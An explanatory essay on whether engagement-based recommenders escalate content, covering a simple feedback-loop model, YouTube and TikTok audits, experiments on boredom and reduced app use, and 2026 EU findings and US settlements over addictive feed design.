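A feed can supply more and more of something while the viewer's tastes stay exactly the same. Suppose Mara finishes 55% of the frantic clips she sees and 50% of the calm ones. Her feed starts with equal numbers of each. Every week, it sets the share of frantic clips to their share among the clips she finished the week before. If $x_t$ is the share of frantic clips in week $t$, then

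$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}} = \frac{55}{50}\cdot\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}$$

so the ratio of frantic to calm clips grows by 10% a week.

| Weeks of retraining | Frantic share of the feed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 99% |

Within a year, a five-point difference in her finishing rates has removed almost all the calm clips from her feed. The fault is that the system counts finished clips without adjusting for how many of each kind it showed. If it compared finishing rates instead, it would find the same five-point gap every week, with no sign that her taste had grown. Her slight preference decides which kind of clip takes over, unlike in the urn that Facebook's engineers described, where early luck decides which colour does.

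Now suppose that seeing so many frantic clips changes her taste, so that after ten weeks she finishes only 40% of the calm ones. The ratio then grows by 37.5% a week. Five weeks later, frantic clips make up 93% of the feed, compared with 81% if her taste had stayed the same. The share of frantic clips rises in both cases, so to tell them apart the company would have to track what share of calm clips she finishes, and whether it recovers after a fortnight without frantic ones. The loop also doesn't require forward planning, which a system would need in order to change people's tastes for the sake of higher scores later.

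A recommender that shows people more of what they respond to would fill a carpenter's feed with woodworking. It escalates only if people respond slightly better to each more intense level than to the one before, and then the clips get more intense until the recommender runs out of stronger ones. A system that generates its own video might never run out, because it could make stronger clips as needed. This concern is based only on reasoning about the mechanism, since the main audits of recommenders have studied ordinary platforms.

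### The YouTube record

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and vegetarianism to veganism. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes some early audits that supported this account, in which researchers followed chains of YouTube recommendations and found that they led towards more extreme content. But these chains show only what someone would see if they kept accepting recommendations, and don't show how many people do that.

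In *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (2021), Hosseinmardi and colleagues used browsing panel data from 2016 to 2019 to study what more than 300,000 Americans watched. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the news audience, and their viewing matched what they read elsewhere on the web. The study found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch these videos.

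In *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023), Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues combined browsing records with surveys of 1,181 people in 2020. A small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of alternative and extremist channels. Many of them subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended.

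Panels still can't show what the same person would have watched without the recommender. *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) addressed this with automated accounts that replayed real people's viewing histories. Some accounts then continued with what the person had watched next, while others picked from the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of partisan videos. When an account with a history of heavy partisan viewing switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, though the homepage adjusted more slowly.

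This is good evidence against the supply claim for political videos on recent YouTube. It is less informative about the early reports, because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. The method also assumes that a person's viewing history reflects her own choices. If years of recommendations had already made her more partisan, the bot would copy that taste, and it would be counted as her own choice. The counterfactual bots can therefore separate choice from the recommender's influence at a given time, but they can't rule out an earlier change in what the person needs.

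### Why audits of short-video feeds disagree

On TikTok and similar feeds, the next clip plays without the viewer choosing it, so a viewer can express a preference just by not swiping. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an audit with more than 100 automated accounts that found watch time to be central to what TikTok recommends. It also cites evidence that the feed often amplifies an interest within 200 recommendations. The median user watches about 90 videos a day and so reaches 200 recommendations in a little over two days.

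Researchers and campaigners have started test accounts from different material, with very different results.

| Platform | Accounts | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | A child's account that engaged with a few sad videos | In some cases, a stream of depressive videos, some with suicidal thoughts, in under an hour |
| TikTok | Started from left-leaning videos | A push towards right-leaning videos |
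| YouTube Shorts | Started from the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's presidential election | A rapid shift to entertainment and other non-political topics |
| TikTok, YouTube and Instagram | Registered as 13-year-olds or as older users | Harmful content sooner and more often for the 13-year-olds |
| TikTok | Young people's and adults' accounts | No difference in exposure to harmful content |

The evidence about sad videos comes from research by Amnesty International. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) describes this research on the campaign's behalf. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift* summarises the political audits and the finding of no difference by age, while *Towards an Automated Framework* cites the comparison that found an age difference. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*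 (2025) also cites evidence that Shorts drifts quickly from controversial videos to apolitical ones.

The drifts towards despair and towards entertainment may have the same cause. A recommender that maximises watch time will move most accounts from videos about a territorial dispute to funnier ones, because most people watch funny clips for longer. If an account lingers on sad clips, it will supply more of those. An audit's result therefore depends heavily on how its accounts behave. An account that engages with every sad video shows what a child with that habit would get, but many children would swipe some of those videos away.

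Audit results also depend on the platform, the date and the definition of harm. One audit may count only illegal or dangerous videos as harmful, while another also counts sad ones. The accounts that began with left-leaning videos and received right-leaning ones give the clearest sign that the algorithm was pushing content, because they had shown no interest in that material. But right-leaning videos may have been more popular at the time, and a change of political side isn't necessarily a move to something stronger.

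An audit with artificial accounts also can't test whether people come to need stronger stimulation. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) draws on 396 profiles that researchers created on three platforms, and such profiles can't become habituated to content. Amnesty also spoke to young people and bereaved parents, who said TikTok's feed had made teenagers' depression and self-harm worse. Their testimony is a serious reason to investigate, but without a comparison group it can't show how often the feed causes such harm. TikTok disputes the findings and points to its safety rules and user controls.

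Many of these cases involve repetition more than escalation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) defines the "rabbit hole" as endless exposure to similar videos, for example about sadness, isolation or body image. A teenager in a rabbit hole gets too little novelty and could be harmed even if no clip is stronger than the last.

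### Switching videos to escape boredom

Constant novelty may also fail to relieve the boredom that makes people want it. Tam and Inzlicht (2024), in *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, ran seven studies with a total of 1,223 people. In the first, 140 US adults spent ten minutes watching a set of boring videos and ten watching a set of interesting ones. On average, they skipped to the next video 9.6 times in the boring set and 6.3 times in the interesting one. In the next study, 231 students imagined watching with and without the ability to skip. They predicted that skipping would make them less bored, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 81% said they would prefer to have the option.

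In the other five studies, each participant spent a few minutes with a single video or article and a few minutes free to switch, in random order, and rated their boredom from 1 to 7 after each period.

| People | What they could switch between | Boredom with one item | Boredom with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 students | Short videos | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| 166 students | Parts of a long video | 3.02 | 3.47 |
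| 174 students | Anything on YouTube | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| 178 US adults | Short articles | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| 175 US adults | Short videos | 2.38 | 2.40 |

The students were more bored when they could switch, the opposite of what other students had predicted. The effects were small, at 0.25, 0.23 and 0.16 standard deviations. In the first two of these studies, students also found switching less satisfying and less meaningful, but on YouTube only boredom differed. The YouTube comparison was slightly biased against switching. Students had unlimited time to choose their single video before the ten minutes began, but in the switching condition they searched during the ten minutes, and 29% of them spent more than a fifth of that time searching.

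Among the older and more varied adults, the overall effect disappeared, but the order of the two conditions mattered. In the last study, boredom ratings rose from 2.04 to 2.51 among people who started with one video and could then switch, and from 2.30 to 2.69 among people who started by switching and then had to stay with one video. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that sampling many videos may have raised people's standards, so that a single video then seemed duller. Of all their experimental results, this comes closest to showing that novelty makes people need more of it.

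A simpler explanation is that people were more bored in the second half of the session whatever they were doing. If boredom rose by 0.43 points between the halves and switching added only 0.04, the change within each group would be exactly what was observed. (The group that started by switching was also about 0.2 points more bored overall, a difference small enough to be chance.) Tam and Inzlicht doubt this explanation because boredom didn't rise in the same way in their pilot tests. Using only the ratings from the first half avoids the problem. In those ratings, boredom was higher with switching in both adult studies, but the difference in the last one could easily be chance, and Tam and Inzlicht calculate that confirming an effect that small would take 872 people.

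There is modest evidence that switching makes young people more bored when they watch videos. If that is right, a system based on real-time reward could fail Mara even if it responded to her perfectly, because it would treat each skip as a request for another clip when she might have been happier with one good film.

### Habit, and trials of using less

Better evidence about need comes from experiments that change how much people use these apps. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to cut their social media use temporarily. People still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that using social media makes people want it more later. When people could limit their own screen time, they used their phones substantially less. From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

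This evidence supports the claim that people come to want more time on such apps, but not the claim that they need stronger stimulation. Someone can develop a strong habit of watching gentle cooking videos without needing more intense ones. Neither *Digital Addiction* nor the chatbot trial tested whether people needed more intense material to enjoy themselves as much as before, though the chatbot trial found rising attachment.

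Trials in which people give up an app provide more direct evidence about harm. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports two large experiments run before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations more on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041 standard deviations. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

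In *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being*, Castelo and colleagues (2025) had 467 people block the internet on their phones for two weeks. On average, all three outcomes improved, and 91% of people improved on at least one. The 91% figure is weak evidence, because about 88% of people would improve on at least one measure by chance if each were independently as likely to go up as down. The average improvements are better evidence, though people knew they had given up mobile internet and may have expected to feel better.

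These trials suggest that heavy use makes some people slightly worse off. They can't show that novelty is the cause, because people who leave Facebook also stop seeing advertising, holiday photos and arguments with relatives. An average effect near zero may also hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people, which is the regulators' main worry.

### What authorities required in 2026

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (February 2026) says that TikTok did not adequately assess how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender could harm users. According to the Commission, constantly "rewarding" people with new content fuels the urge to scroll. The Commission also says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people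 open it. It considers TikTok's tools for managing screen time too easy to dismiss, and wants the company to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. Their owner, Meta, could be fined up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.

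The rabbit-hole findings against TikTok followed on 6 November. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the investigators concluded that it had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". All of these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before any final decision.

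In the United States, the largest case ended in a settlement. Less than ten days into a trial in California, Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its platforms for teenagers, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report. It admitted no wrongdoing. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, lists the main terms for users under 18:

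- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

TikTok settled with Alabama a month later and made concessions that look similar. Both deals have unusual payment terms. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, points out that $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on the states persuading its competitors to accept similar commitments, and that Alabama's payout more than doubles if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. According to Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?*, some observers doubt that a law requiring Meta's concessions would have survived a constitutional challenge. Because Meta's case ended without a verdict,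 the settlement is not evidence that its feeds harmed anyone or that the new rules will help.

### Measured effects of stopping points and plainer feeds

Some of these remedies have been tested, mostly on adults. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Schaffner and colleagues turned off autoplay for some of 76 American Netflix users, which shortened their average session and reduced how much they watched each day. A pause between episodes seems to give people a chance to notice that they have had enough. But the sample was small, and the result may not apply to TikTok, where clips are much shorter than a Netflix episode.

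In a larger trial, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. Sorting by date breaks the feedback loop, because what Mara finished last week no longer determines what comes next, but it also lets through whatever the ranking was filtering out.

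Time limits probably reduce use, especially if a teenager can't dismiss them, but they do little about what the feed contains. Amnesty's test accounts sometimes reached a stream of depressive videos in under an hour, so a teenager with a two-hour limit could still watch them for more than an hour. Dittmer argues that regulators should instead require safer feeds by default, built on preferences that people state openly, with no infinite scroll or autoplay. Defaults matter because a teenager already absorbed in her feed may be the least likely to look for the option to turn personalisation off.

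None of these trials tested whether people regain their enjoyment of milder material. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning adult volunteers to a personalised or a chronological feed for two months and asking everyone to rate the same calm clips at the start, at the end and after a two-week break. If the personalised group came to enjoy the clips less, recovery after the break would suggest satiation, while a decline that lasted through several longer breaks would suggest a change in taste. To find out whether that group now needed stronger clips, researchers would also have to show both groups more intense ones and compare how intense a clip had to be to get the same rating as before.
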